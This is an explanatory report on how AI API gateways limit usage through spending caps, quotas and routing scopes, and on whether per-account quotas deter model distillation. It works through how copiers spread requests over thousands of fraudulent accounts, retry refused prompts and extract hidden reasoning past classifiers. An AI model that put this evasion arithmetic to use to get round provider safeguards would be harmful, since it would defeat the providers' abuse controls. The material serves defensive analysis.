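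OpenAI and Anthropic have chosen different compromises. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of its maximum output length and an estimate based on its character count, and tells customers to set the maximum close to the length they expect. That length is harder to guess for a reasoning model because, as OpenAI points out, the maximum has to cover the model's reasoning as well as the visible answer. Anthropic estimates input tokens at the start of a request and corrects the estimate during it. It ignores the maximum and counts output tokens as the model produces them, so customers can set a generous maximum without losing quota. However, the gateway has to admit requests before their output can be counted, so the answers may exceed the limit.

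Parallel calls can far exceed a money budget if the gateway charges for a call only when it finishes. Suppose a key has used $99 of a $100 budget, and 200 calls that will cost $2 each arrive together. The gateway finds $1 left each time it checks the balance, so it lets every call through, and the key spends $499 in total. If the gateway allowed only ten calls at a time, the total would stop at $119. Reserving the money for each call before it starts would prevent the overshoot, as long as the gateway checks the balance and makes the reservation in a single step that no other call can interrupt.

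A busy gateway also runs on several servers. If *k* servers each keep their own counter and apply the full limit, a caller whose requests reach all of them can use *k* times the limit, so ten servers with a limit of 60 requests a minute would admit 600. Giving each server a limit of 6 prevents this, but a caller whose requests all reach one server is then held to 6 a minute. A shared counter is accurate, but every request must wait for it. If it fails, the operator can refuse all requests, which takes the service down, or admit them all, which removes the quota. In some designs, the servers compare their totals every few seconds, which allows a small overshoot.

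Agents, which are programs that let a model plan and carry out a series of steps, make usage still harder to predict because they may call the model repeatedly, run code and retry whatever fails. Eilon Cohen, who leads security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one user request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations. A limit of 20 questions a day for each clerk therefore does little to control the insurer's bill if its application counts only the questions. The gateway has to count every call each question triggers.

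### Limits inside limits

Most organisations need several quotas at once. The insurer might allow $10,000 a month for the whole company, $3,000 for the claims department and $200 for the letter summariser's key. Its gateway should admit a request only if enough is left in all three quotas. If the key has $150 left but the department has $40, the key can spend only $40.

Anthropic lets customers divide their organisation into workspaces and set limits for each. An organisation allowed 40,000 input tokens a minute could restrict one workspace to 30,000, which leaves at least 10,000 for the others. OpenAI sets limits for organisations and for projects within them. It doesn't limit a customer's individual users, but it advises customers to do so, by the day, week or month, to protect against automated and high-volume misuse. The customer's gateway is a natural place to set these limits. Cloudflare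 supports budgets for each user or team, and Workato lets customers write a set of limits once and attach it to many keys and routes.

An outer limit matters most when people can create their own keys. An employee who can make ten keys with a $200 limit on each can spend $2,000 unless another limit covers all ten. LLM Gateway, which customers can host themselves, has lifetime and recurring spending limits for each key. Its rules about which models a caller may reach also apply to teams and members, but its guide to keys describes spending limits only for individual keys.

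Because of the outer limit, a program that malfunctions and uses up the insurer's entire allowance also stops the policyholders' assistant. The insurer can prevent this by setting departmental limits that add up to no more than the company's, but then some departments will be refused while others have unused allowance. Anthropic allows workspace limits to add up to more than the organisation's limit, and enforces both.

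A spending limit on one part of an organisation's account can miss some usage. On Anthropic's platform, a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop some kinds of usage, including usage from the web console, from agents that Anthropic hosts, and from Claude Code, its programming tool, when an employee signs in with a console account. The organisation's limit covers all of these, so customers would be unwise to depend on the workspace limit alone.

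### Stopping the caller or sending a warning

When a key reaches its spending limit, LLM Gateway refuses further requests until someone changes the limit or, for a recurring limit, the next period begins. It can also send a warning when spending reaches a set percentage of the budget, from 50% to 100%, with a default of 80%.

The faster money is being spent, the less time a budget warning leaves to react. On a monthly budget of $3,000, a warning at 80% leaves $600. That lasts six days if the insurer is spending a normal $100 a day, but only an hour if a faulty agent or a thief is spending $10 a minute. An hour may not be enough if the warning email arrives at 3 a.m. A percentage of the budget is therefore a poor alarm for sudden misuse, and the operator would do better to watch for unusually fast spending as well.

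A hard stop works without anyone monitoring it, but it cuts off honest users along with the abuser. When a customer reaches its tier's monthly cap, Anthropic pauses access until the first day of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. An attacker could flood the insurer's assistant with long questions until the budget ran out. The cap would protect the insurer from a ruinous bill, but policyholders would lose their assistant. Separate limits for each policyholder make this attack harder. OpenAI suggests either a hard cap or a manual review for users who exceed their limit. For the insurer, it seems sensible to combine early warnings about the company's total with hard caps on individual policyholders and keys, because stopping one caller does much less damage than stopping all of them.

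The customer's software also has to handle the refusal correctly. Many programs automatically resend a request after a rate-limit error, since waiting a few seconds usually solves the problem. When a customer exceeds its monthly cap, Anthropic returns the same type of error but without a suggested waiting time, and resending will fail until access resumes. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending can stay blocked for longer.

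Delays weaken any limit. If spending data reaches the gateway 15 minutes late and a caller is using $10 a minute, the caller can go $150 over budget before the gateway refuses any requests. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that changes to enforced spend limits can also take time to apply, so a customer that lowers its limit during an attack can't assume the new limit applies immediately.

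A provider's default cap is also a poor substitute for a budget. In OpenAI's table of late September 2026, a customer who had paid $1,000 in total qualified for a usage limit of $200,000 a month. That is useful to a growing business, but far more than most small companies could afford to lose. For keys with low spending and no limit, LLM Gateway suggests a much smaller limit, such as $10 a week. Spending can still reach double that amount around the time the budget resets, but a $20 loss is tolerable.

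### What OWASP and MITRE recommend

Two widely used security references recommend limits on model usage. The first is *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common software risks. It covers applications that let people run a model excessively and without control. The resulting threats include attacks that overload a service, the copying of models, and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up a pay-per-use bill. OWASP recommended rate limits and quotas for each source of requests, limits on input size, timeouts for resource-intensive operations, a cap on queued actions, and monitoring for unusual usage.

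OWASP (2026) moved unbounded consumption from tenth place to sixth in the new edition of its list, published in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the revised entry focuses on how much less a request can cost the attacker than the victim. An attacker can spend almost nothing to trigger a long chain of reasoning or a series of tool calls. OWASP considers limits on the number of requests no longer enough and says operators also need token-based cost controls, spending caps and "circuit breakers" for agents. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a circuit breaker halts an agent that is stuck in a loop or starting too many layers of further calls.

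The higher ranking doesn't show that such attacks have become more common, because practitioners' votes account for three-quarters of each entry's score. The rest comes from 6,639 incidents in public vulnerability databases. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of these attacks, still calls the subject an emerging area.

The second reference is ATLAS, the American research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Course of Action*, a copy kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gives its advice on queries as "Limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform." Limiting both is sound, since a rate limit alone lets a caller who stays under it continue indefinitely. ATLAS recommends the measure against copying, denial of service and attacks in which someone refines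 an input over many attempts.

The advice counts queries rather than the resources they use, which suits the attack that MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes, where an attacker sends a huge number of ordinary, simple requests to overwhelm the system or raise its running costs. A token limit would catch this attack late because each request is so small, while a request limit would miss the few very resource-intensive calls that concern OWASP, so a gateway needs both. The advice also assumes that the gateway can tell users apart, which it can't do when someone spreads queries over many accounts.

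### When one answer is enough

All of these limits rest on the assumption that harm grows with use. But the policyholder who asks the insurer's assistant how to grow a dangerous bacterium needs only one good answer. If that answer is 2,000 tokens long, Anthropic's lowest standard limit for Opus 5.5 allows 200 of them every minute. Even if the insurer restricted each policyholder to 10,000 output tokens a day, which might be too few for a complicated claim, the quota would still allow five. A quota low enough to block the dangerous answer would also block every helpful answer of the same length.

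Quotas are more effective when someone is spending another person's money. If each dollar of use does a dollar of damage, halving the budget halves the greatest possible loss. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) records one estimate that unauthorised use of a single model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day, and a budget of $200 would remove nearly all of that. Overloading a service takes many calls or very large ones, and copying a model's behaviour takes many answers, so a quota can at least slow both. With the bacterium, almost all the harm comes from the first few thousand tokens, so cutting a daily quota from a million tokens to 100,000 would prevent almost none of it.

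A defender of quotas could reply that the model will usually refuse, so the policyholder may have to ask many times in different ways. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

When *p* is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of success and 100 attempts have about 10%. A quota that cuts a person from 1,000 attempts a day to 100 therefore makes each day safer, but after ten days the total chance is back at 63%. This nine-day delay helps only if someone reviews the refused requests in that time and stops the person making them. The quota makes no difference if the first attempt succeeds. The calculation also treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, and a person who learns from each refusal would probably need fewer.

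A dangerous project may also take more than one answer. Somebody growing a bacterium would run into practical problems and come back with more questions. Even so, 50 answers a day at 2,000 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens. A clerk who drafts letters with the assistant all day could easily use that many, so the operator can't tell the two apart by how much they use.

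## Whether per-caller quotas stop a model from being copied

A company that wants to train a student model on another model's answers may collect millions of them, so a per-caller quota should make copying harder. How much harder depends on how many callers the company can pose as.

### How many accounts a copier needs

Suppose a copier wants *Q* answers in *T* days and the provider allows each account *q* requests a day. One account can collect *qT* answers in that time, so the copier needs

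$$N = \frac{Q}{qT}$$

accounts. For 16 million answers in 60 days, that means about 267 accounts under a quota of 1,000 a day and 2,667 under a quota of 100.

A tighter quota makes the copier buy more accounts, so how much it adds to the copier's costs depends on the price of an account. Good prices for verified accounts with AI providers are lacking, so the table uses two prices from related markets. The first is $2.10, the lowest price DomainTools found for a verified email or social media account. The second is $30, a little more than dealers charged for an iris scan.

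| Daily quota per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2.10 each | Cost at $30 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 267 | $560 | $8,000 |
| 100 | 2,667 | $5,600 | $80,000 |
| 10 | 26,667 | $56,000 | $800,000 |

The answers also cost money. If each is 2,000 tokens long and the provider charges $25 per million tokens, one answer costs 5 cents and 16 million cost $800,000. Even the $30 accounts add only 1% to that bill under a quota of 1,000 answers a day, but they double it if the quota is 10.

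A quota binds when the accounts it forces a copier to buy cost more than the copier will pay. If accounts cost *c* each and the copier has a budget of *B* for them, this happens when

$$q < \frac{cQ}{BT}$$

A copier with $100,000 to spend on $30 accounts can copy the model unless each account's quota is below 80 requests a day. If accounts cost $2.10, the quota has to be below 6 requests a day to prevent copying. Many legitimate users send more than 80 requests a day, especially if they use agents.

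So far every account has survived for the full 60 days. If the provider instead closes each account after *L* days, the copier has to keep replacing them and uses up

$$M = \frac{Q}{qL}$$

accounts altogether. With a quota of 1,000 and a life of three days, *M* is 5,333, which costs $160,000 at $30 each. Shortening the life of an account from 60 days to three therefore costs the copier as much as cutting the quota from 1,000 to 50. Honest customers would notice the lower quota every day, but they would notice the faster closures only when the provider closed one of their accounts by mistake.

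The formula also no longer includes *T*, the length of the campaign. A copier whose accounts stay open can take twice as long and use half as many, but taking longer doesn't reduce the number of accounts needed if they keep being closed. The model being copied also goes out of date in the meantime. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of a campaign that it attributed to MiniMax, a Chinese developer, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

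Real accounts have several limits at once, and the tightest one sets *q*. At Anthropic's lowest standard tier, the limit of 400,000 output tokens a minute would let a single account produce 16 million answers of 2,000 tokens in about 56 days. The $500 monthly spending cap is much tighter. It covers 10,000 of those answers, even if the input is free, so the copier would need about 800 accounts. But caps rise as customers spend more. OpenAI gives a customer who has paid $1,000 a monthly limit of $200,000, and at the same price per token, two accounts with that limit would be enough. Two accounts spending that much would attract attention, which may give a copier more reason to use many accounts than the quota does.

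### What the disclosed campaigns took from each account

The companies' own figures give a rough idea of how close real copiers came to such limits. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The exchanges came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 667 each. Anthropic didn't say how long the campaigns lasted. The average would be about 11 exchanges per account per day over 60 days, or 22 over 30 days.

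Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, and over 23 million to Moonshot, both between May and July. It also attributed over 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, over 3.4 million to Z.ai (also called Zhipu) in 17 days of June and July, and over 400,000 to Xiaomi in 20 days of March and April. The total is about 190 million, roughly twelve times the February total. Some of the increase may come from better detection.

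The campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July was tiny by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The count includes only requests that matched a pattern used to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and OpenAI didn't say how many of them succeeded. OpenAI also found related prompts from a cluster of more than 15,000 users, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

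| Campaign | Exchanges or requests | Period | Accounts | Per account per day | What the division assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek, disclosed in February | Over 16 million | Not stated | About 24,000 | 11 | The campaigns lasted 60 days |
| Alibaba at its peak | Nearly 3 million | One day | Over 3,500 | About 860 | All the accounts were active that day |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | 5,380 | 6 | All the accounts lasted ten days |
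| Z.ai, cleaning up copied reasoning | 770,609 | 10 days | 273 | 282 | All of it went through the 273 accounts |
| Z.ai, all traffic | Over 3 million | The same 10 days | 273 | About 1,100 | Z.ai used no other accounts |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days | Over 1,500 | 13 | All the accounts lasted 20 days |
| Requests that OpenAI matched to an extraction pattern | 16,000 | 2 days | Over 4,000 users | 2 | Each user was active on both days |

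The figure of 3,500 accounts for Alibaba applies to the peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Dividing the total of 151 million exchanges by 3,500 would be meaningless, because the first of Alibaba's two main pools alone contained nearly 5,000 accounts.

To hinder most of these campaigns, a uniform quota would have had to be impractically low. If the February campaigns lasted 60 days, a limit of 10 requests per account per day would barely have affected them, yet a clerk at the insurance company could reach it in a morning. Alibaba and Z.ai sent far more requests per account. A limit of 100 a day would have forced Alibaba to find 30,000 accounts for its busiest day instead of 3,500, and Z.ai to find 3,000 instead of 273. That would have been a real obstacle, but perhaps not an insurmountable one, since Anthropic had already found a single relay network running more than 20,000 fraudulent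 accounts at once.

These averages probably understate how busy the accounts were. The same relay network mixed copying with requests from unrelated customers, and those requests used quota without appearing in the count. The averages also hide differences between campaigns. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges in the February disclosure came through only hundreds of accounts, so those accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average.

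The figures may be low because quotas forced the copiers to spread their requests across more accounts, so they don't show that quotas were irrelevant. Anthropic thought the synchronised traffic it attributed to DeepSeek suggested an attempt to increase throughput and reliability and to avoid detection. A copier needs to worry about throughput only if each account has a limit. Neither of Anthropic's disclosures gives the limits that applied to the accounts. Outsiders could judge much better what the limits achieved if Anthropic published how many of the banned accounts had been running at their limit.

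### How many answers are enough

The arithmetic also depends on *Q*, and some attacks need a much smaller *Q* than the 16 million that three campaigns collected. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model with 650 queries, which a single account with a quota of 100 a day could send within a week.

The partial theft of production language models by Carlini and colleagues in 2024 was also cheap, because they were solving for a limited number of unknowns. In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of *h* numbers by a fixed matrix **W** to give a score to each token in its vocabulary:

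$$\mathbf{z} = \mathbf{W}\mathbf{g}$$

Here **g** is the list of *h* numbers, which changes with the prompt, and **z** is the list of scores. A vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but every **z** is a combination of the same *h* columns of **W**. An attacker who collects slightly more than *h* complete lists will find that the extra ones are combinations of the earlier ones. This reveals *h*, and the lists also reveal **W** up to a change of coordinates. The APIs didn't return complete lists, so the researchers had to reconstruct each one from many requests, but the attack still cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. OpenAI and Google responded by changing what their APIs would return. A quota low enough to prevent $20 of use would also have blocked most customers.

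Distillation has no such endpoint. The student usually improves as it sees more answers, so a quota that halves the copier's collection will probably leave it with a worse student, but not one that is only half as good. Anthropic says its research found that distillation could bring significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer. If the claim holds even for the smallest campaign, Xiaomi's, 400,000 exchanges would be more than enough, and 67 accounts could collect them in 60 days under a quota of 100 a day per account.

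In an even smaller case disclosed by Google, a single campaign sent over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Seventeen accounts could send that many in 60 days under the same quota. Anthropic also caught a company testing over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for getting at Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger attack. Two accounts could run that test in 60 days, so a quota strict enough to make the larger attack expensive would hardly affect the preparation for it.

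A copier can also get transcripts without sending any requests. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company SenseTime trained on Claude conversations it had bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Qian had found no confirmation that relays systematically sold such logs. Anthropic's account is evidence that at least some intermediaries did, though it comes from the company whose model was copied. Per-caller quotas can do little to stop this trade, because the transcripts come from thousands of people, each using the model for an ordinary purpose and perhaps well within their quota.

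### A limit as an alarm

The US government's advice focuses more on detecting copiers than on limiting how much they can use a model. In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended three immediate actions: better detection, altered answers and shared intelligence. They did not include a lower limit for every caller in that list.

Under detection, however, the agencies advised providers to watch for three signs that depend on knowing how much a caller uses: new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, subscriptions with usage out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large enterprise. The ratio of usage to price matters because, according to the agencies, Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

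A quota makes these signs easier to see. Few honest customers use their full allowance in their first hour, so an account that does so stands out. If the provider then closes it, the quota has helped to shorten *L*, even though the limit itself stopped very little. A copier can make each account look ordinary by running it slowly, but at 50 requests a day under a quota of 1,000, the copier needs 20 times as many accounts to send the same number of requests. Fear of detection therefore limits copiers as a much stricter quota would, without restricting honest customers.

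The agencies also warned that copiers automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them, and that they check the quality of the answers for signs of tampering. Anthropic says that Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to its second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Some of the accounts Alibaba used had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Banning a shared pool can therefore interrupt several copiers at once, but sharing also lets a copier rent capacity that somebody else has already set up.

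### What the companies say worked

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the data harvested in distillation attacks by about 90% to 99%, as reported in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic measured reasoning tokens, and copiers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before. That figure wouldn't necessarily include a copier that collects Claude's ordinary answers without the reasoning behind them.

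The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists five changes: controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, account bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests. Anthropic applied the caps to persistent abusers, which is more sensible than lowering everybody's limit but requires identifying the abusers first. The published figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the caps.

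The earlier formula helps to separate these effects. If only a fraction *s* of the copier's requests return data it can use, then the number of accounts it uses up becomes

$$M = \frac{Q}{s\,q\,L}$$

where *Q* now counts usable results. A quota lowers *q*, bans shorten *L*, and a classifier or a change to the API lowers *s*. The three multiply, so a tenfold reduction in any of them makes the copier use ten times as many accounts. They differ in what they cost everyone else. If Anthropic had achieved its whole reduction by lowering *q*, a customer who used to have 1,000 requests a day would now have between 10 and 100.

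Charging for blocked requests makes a low *s* more expensive. A copier that pays 5 cents per attempt and succeeds once in 100 attempts spends $5 on each result. That could deter a copier more than the price of accounts does, but it would do little to deter one that uses stolen cards or keys, since somebody else pays.

OpenAI has published a more specific test of *s*. In an internal evaluation, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had generated for an earlier prompt. They succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones, a 270-fold reduction. To make copying equally difficult with quotas alone, a provider would have to cut a limit of 1,000 requests a day to fewer than four.

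A real copier would choose an easier method if there was one. *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, an account of the same work in the Spanish newspaper OKDiario, gives the results for a second attack, which tried to extract the reasoning for the request in progress. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, so an attacker now needs about 111 attempts for each success. OpenAI used six different attacking models and let them adapt to the responses, which is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts. The test still can't show what a determined company would find over several months. Anthropic has watched a copier test thousands of methods to find a few that work.

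OpenAI also said in November that it was taking action each week against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts involved in copying campaigns, and that the pace had increased noticeably over the summer. These numbers measure effort more than success, because they would rise if OpenAI became better at finding accounts but also if copiers opened more of them. Replacing 10,000 accounts a week would cost $21,000 at $2.10 each and $300,000 at $30. A large company could easily afford the first sum, but the second might make it look for another way.

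All of these results come from the companies themselves, and independent researchers would struggle to reproduce them without access to the traffic. If a new extraction method gets past the classifier, the provider may also fail to count the tokens it extracts, so the provider's estimate could fall even if extraction has not. Anthropic says its safety system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of cases. If that means 0.1% of all requests, a provider handling a hypothetical 100 million requests a day could still block up to 100,000 legitimate ones.

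Enforcement costs the companies revenue. According to The Tribune, Anthropic acknowledged in a blog post that it had turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic from malicious networks. At $25 per million, a trillion output tokens would sell for $25 million. A provider therefore has some reason to be slow to close paying accounts, which matters because so much depends on *L*.

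One episode gives better evidence that safeguards other than quotas changed a copier's behaviour. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Claude Fable, which had stronger cybersecurity safeguards than older models. The attacks went badly, and Z.ai gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they ththe safeguards there were weaker. The protection on Fable seems to have worked, but the copying moved to other models, so part of a 99% reduction reported by one provider may be copying that moved to its competitors.

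### The dispute over the accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the charges had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had copied OpenAI's models. The Straits Times reports that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's October claims.

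By the end of September, OpenAI had attributed a core part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though it was unsure whether everyone involved belonged to a single operation. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. Companies have reason to keep their tracing methods secret, since publishing them would help the next copier, but outsiders must then rely on the word of Moonshot's direct competitor.

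American officials have made the same accusations, but it's hard to tell how independent their accusations are. In April, a White House memo reported by ASIS International described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI added StepFun to the list of accused companies and said the Chinese government probably knew about the copying.

Parts of the agencies' account conflict with model release dates and with Anthropic's September report. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied several American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and R1 came out early that year. DeepSeek later updated both of its models, which might explain some of the confusion, but it can't have copied GPT-5 by mid-2025. The agencies also say that Moonshot took significant data from Claude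 Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report describes Moonshot sending most of its forwarded requests to Opus, and it attributes the attempt on Fable to Z.ai. These discrepancies suggest that readers should be careful with the advisory's claims about which data went into which model, though they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

American companies also copy other developers' models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, by a developer of the Olmo models at the American research institute Ai2, calls distillation an industry standard and the use of closed APIs for it a long-standing grey area. Nvidia's latest Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese models with openly published weights, and Ai2 trained Olmo on the outputs of both open and closed models. A trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI revealed that Musk's company xAI had been distilling from OpenAI. The Decoder reported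 Google's and OpenAI's complaints about data theft with open irony, since both built their models from other people's writing.

These criticisms weaken the claim that training on a competitor's outputs is shocking in itself, but they are less relevant to stolen cards and false identities. Nvidia can use openly published models without deceiving anyone, whereas Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies of gaining access through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Still, words like "attack" may overstate the legal position. Toner (2026), who testified on the subject to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, noted that the three American companies had treated the copying as a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation.

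Sources disagree most about how much the copying helped. The three agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of copied data. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train three generations of Qwen. Anthropic has a policy interest in the answer because it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In February it argued that people who don't know about the copying wrongly take China's progress as proof that those restrictions have failed.

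A large number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model gained from copying. Most of the 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Z.ai in ten days were used to clean up data it had already copied, and Alibaba also used Claude as an assistant for its own research. An American government centre assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity work, according to The Tribune, and Anthropic says Z.ai developed it with abilities taken from American models. Z.ai's engineers might have produced a strong model anyway. Measuring the contribution of the copied data would require training the same model with and without it.

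OpenAI has run a similar but narrower experiment. It trained two copies of a student model on a teacher model's work on programming and defensive security tasks. One student saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other saw what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. After initial training, the student with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested and fell behind with less, according to OKDiario. OpenAI concluded that protecting the reasoning may limit the spread of dangerous abilities. The mixed result also suggests that a copier can do well with the visible answers, which a provider has to keep selling.

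## Routing scope: which models, regions and functions a credential may reach

Quotas do little against a caller who needs only one good answer, so operators also limit each credential's routing scope, meaning the models, providers, regions and functions it can reach. If the key for the insurance company's letter summariser does not cover a particular model in a particular country, the summariser cannot send that model even one request, however much of its daily quota is left.

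Unlike a scope check, a content filter evaluates the text of the prompt or answer. The summariser could request something dangerous from an approved model and stay within its scope, but a harmless question about the weather would be out of scope if it went to an unapproved model. Scope is usually easier to enforce, because a gateway can normally check it from the destination alone, whereas a filter has to estimate what the text means.

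### What a scope has to cover

Most people think first of the model, but a request can go wrong in other ways.

| Dimension | Rule for the letter summariser | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | One version of one model | A thief with the key uses the most capable model on offer |
| Provider | One company that has a contract with the insurer | Claimants' medical details go to a company that has promised the insurer nothing |
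| Region | Data centres in the European Union | The letters leave the countries where the insurer may process them |
| Function | Text in and text out | Somebody uses the key to read files that another application uploaded |
| Level of safeguards | The ordinary public version | The key reaches a version that refuses fewer dangerous requests |

Functions include fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own examples), storing files, and tools that let a model run code or search the web. They are easy to overlook because a gateway may offer many ways to reach a model. LLM Gateway applies its access rules to chat, images, speech, video, live conversations and several other services. If it checked only chat, a key barred from a model there might still reach it through another service. Its model and price rules don't apply to moderation requests, which screen text for harmful content,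 but its provider and IP address rules do.

A key may also give access to information unrelated to models. In LLM Gateway, for example, any regular project key can read the whole organisation's credit figures. Narrowing a key's model rules doesn't take back outputs already generated, so an operator who discovers that a key had too much access also has to consider those outputs.

### One decision, step by step

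Suppose the insurer has approved an imaginary model called Scribe 4, which runs in Frankfurt, and the summariser's key allows only that model in that region. A programmer changes the application to request "scribe-latest", an alias for whichever version its owner currently chooses. The alias now points to Scribe 5, which runs only in Virginia.

1. The gateway authenticates the key and finds that it is valid and within its quota.
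2. It resolves the alias to a full destination, which is Scribe 5 in Virginia.
3. It compares that destination with the key's scope. The model and the region both fail.
4. It refuses the request without contacting the provider, and tells the programmer which rule was responsible.
5. It records the refusal. One such error after a software update is probably a mistake, but a key that tries twenty models in a minute may be in the hands of a thief who is finding out what it can do.

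A clear error is better than sending the letter to Scribe 4. Switching models would respect the scope, but the programmer would think the application was using Scribe 5 and might draw the wrong conclusions from its answers. LLM Gateway returns error 403 for a request that breaks an access rule and 401 for a key that has expired or reached its spending limit, so a programmer can tell the two problems apart.

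The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because an alias's destination can change after an administrator approves it. If an administrator had approved "scribe-latest" when it led to Scribe 4 in Frankfurt, a gateway that checked only the name would approve today's request and send the letter to Virginia, although nobody at the insurer had changed a rule. LLM Gateway resolves aliases before it applies its rules.

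Several people may have written rules that apply to the same key. In LLM Gateway, an administrator can restrict a team and each of its members, and a member can restrict individual keys. A request has to satisfy all three, so the effective scope is

$$S = S_{\text{team}} \cap S_{\text{member}} \cap S_{\text{key}}$$

A key can reach only what the team's, the member's and the key's own rules all allow, so an employee cannot get around the team's or the member's restrictions by writing generous rules for a key.

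Rules can still allow more than their author intended. In LLM Gateway, a request must satisfy each type of rule separately. Suppose the insurer has reviewed one model at a European cloud provider and another at an American one. If it allows both models and both providers, and each provider sells both models, the key can use four combinations, two of which nobody has reviewed. With five models and four providers, there could be 20 combinations. The routes in Workato's gateway avoid this problem because an administrator can approve only the reviewed pairs of model and provider.

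### Allowing everything or nothing by default

An LLM Gateway key with no rules can reach every model and provider, so the system is default-allow. Workato's design is closer to default-deny, because a key can use only the routes someone has granted it.

A missing rule is easier to notice on a default-deny gateway than on a default-allow one. Suppose a gateway offers 200 models and the summariser needs one. If the administrator forgets to write a rule under default-deny, the summariser fails on its first request and somebody complains. Under default-allow, the summariser works normally, but its key can also reach the 199 models it doesn't need, and nobody has reason to notice until the key leaks.

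The gap widens over time because every unrestricted key can use a new model as soon as a default-allow gateway adds it. A list of forbidden models has the same weakness. An insurer that blocks the three most dangerous models today won't have blocked one that comes out next month.

LLM Gateway retains default-allow for older keys so that existing applications keep working, and suggests adding rules gradually and testing them before they affect live services. Default-deny creates more work for administrators, and a clerk who has to wait two weeks for permission to use a better model may paste claim letters into a private account, where the insurer's gateway can't check them. Default-deny still seems the better choice for a company that handles medical details, as long as somebody can approve reasonable requests within a day or so.

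An LLM Gateway customer can get much of the same protection by restricting members, because a key without rules of its own must still satisfy the rules that apply to the person who created it. Team rules alone aren't enough, since they cover only team members with the developer role and don't restrict keys that an administrator creates.

When a key is restricted to certain IP addresses, LLM Gateway refuses any request whose source address it can't determine. This prevents a thief from getting round the restriction by hiding their address, but an error in the network settings could lock out a whole office.

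### How a scope leaks

Fallbacks are the most obvious way for a request to escape a credential's scope. When Scribe 4 goes down, the insurer's gateway may automatically resend the letter to another model. If the gateway checked the scope only for the first destination, the letter could reach a provider that the insurer has never approved. The gateway therefore has to repeat the check for every destination it tries. In LLM Gateway, for example, retries and fallbacks cannot widen a key's access. With this restriction, the summariser stops working when its only approved model is unavailable, so the insurer may want to approve a second model in advance.

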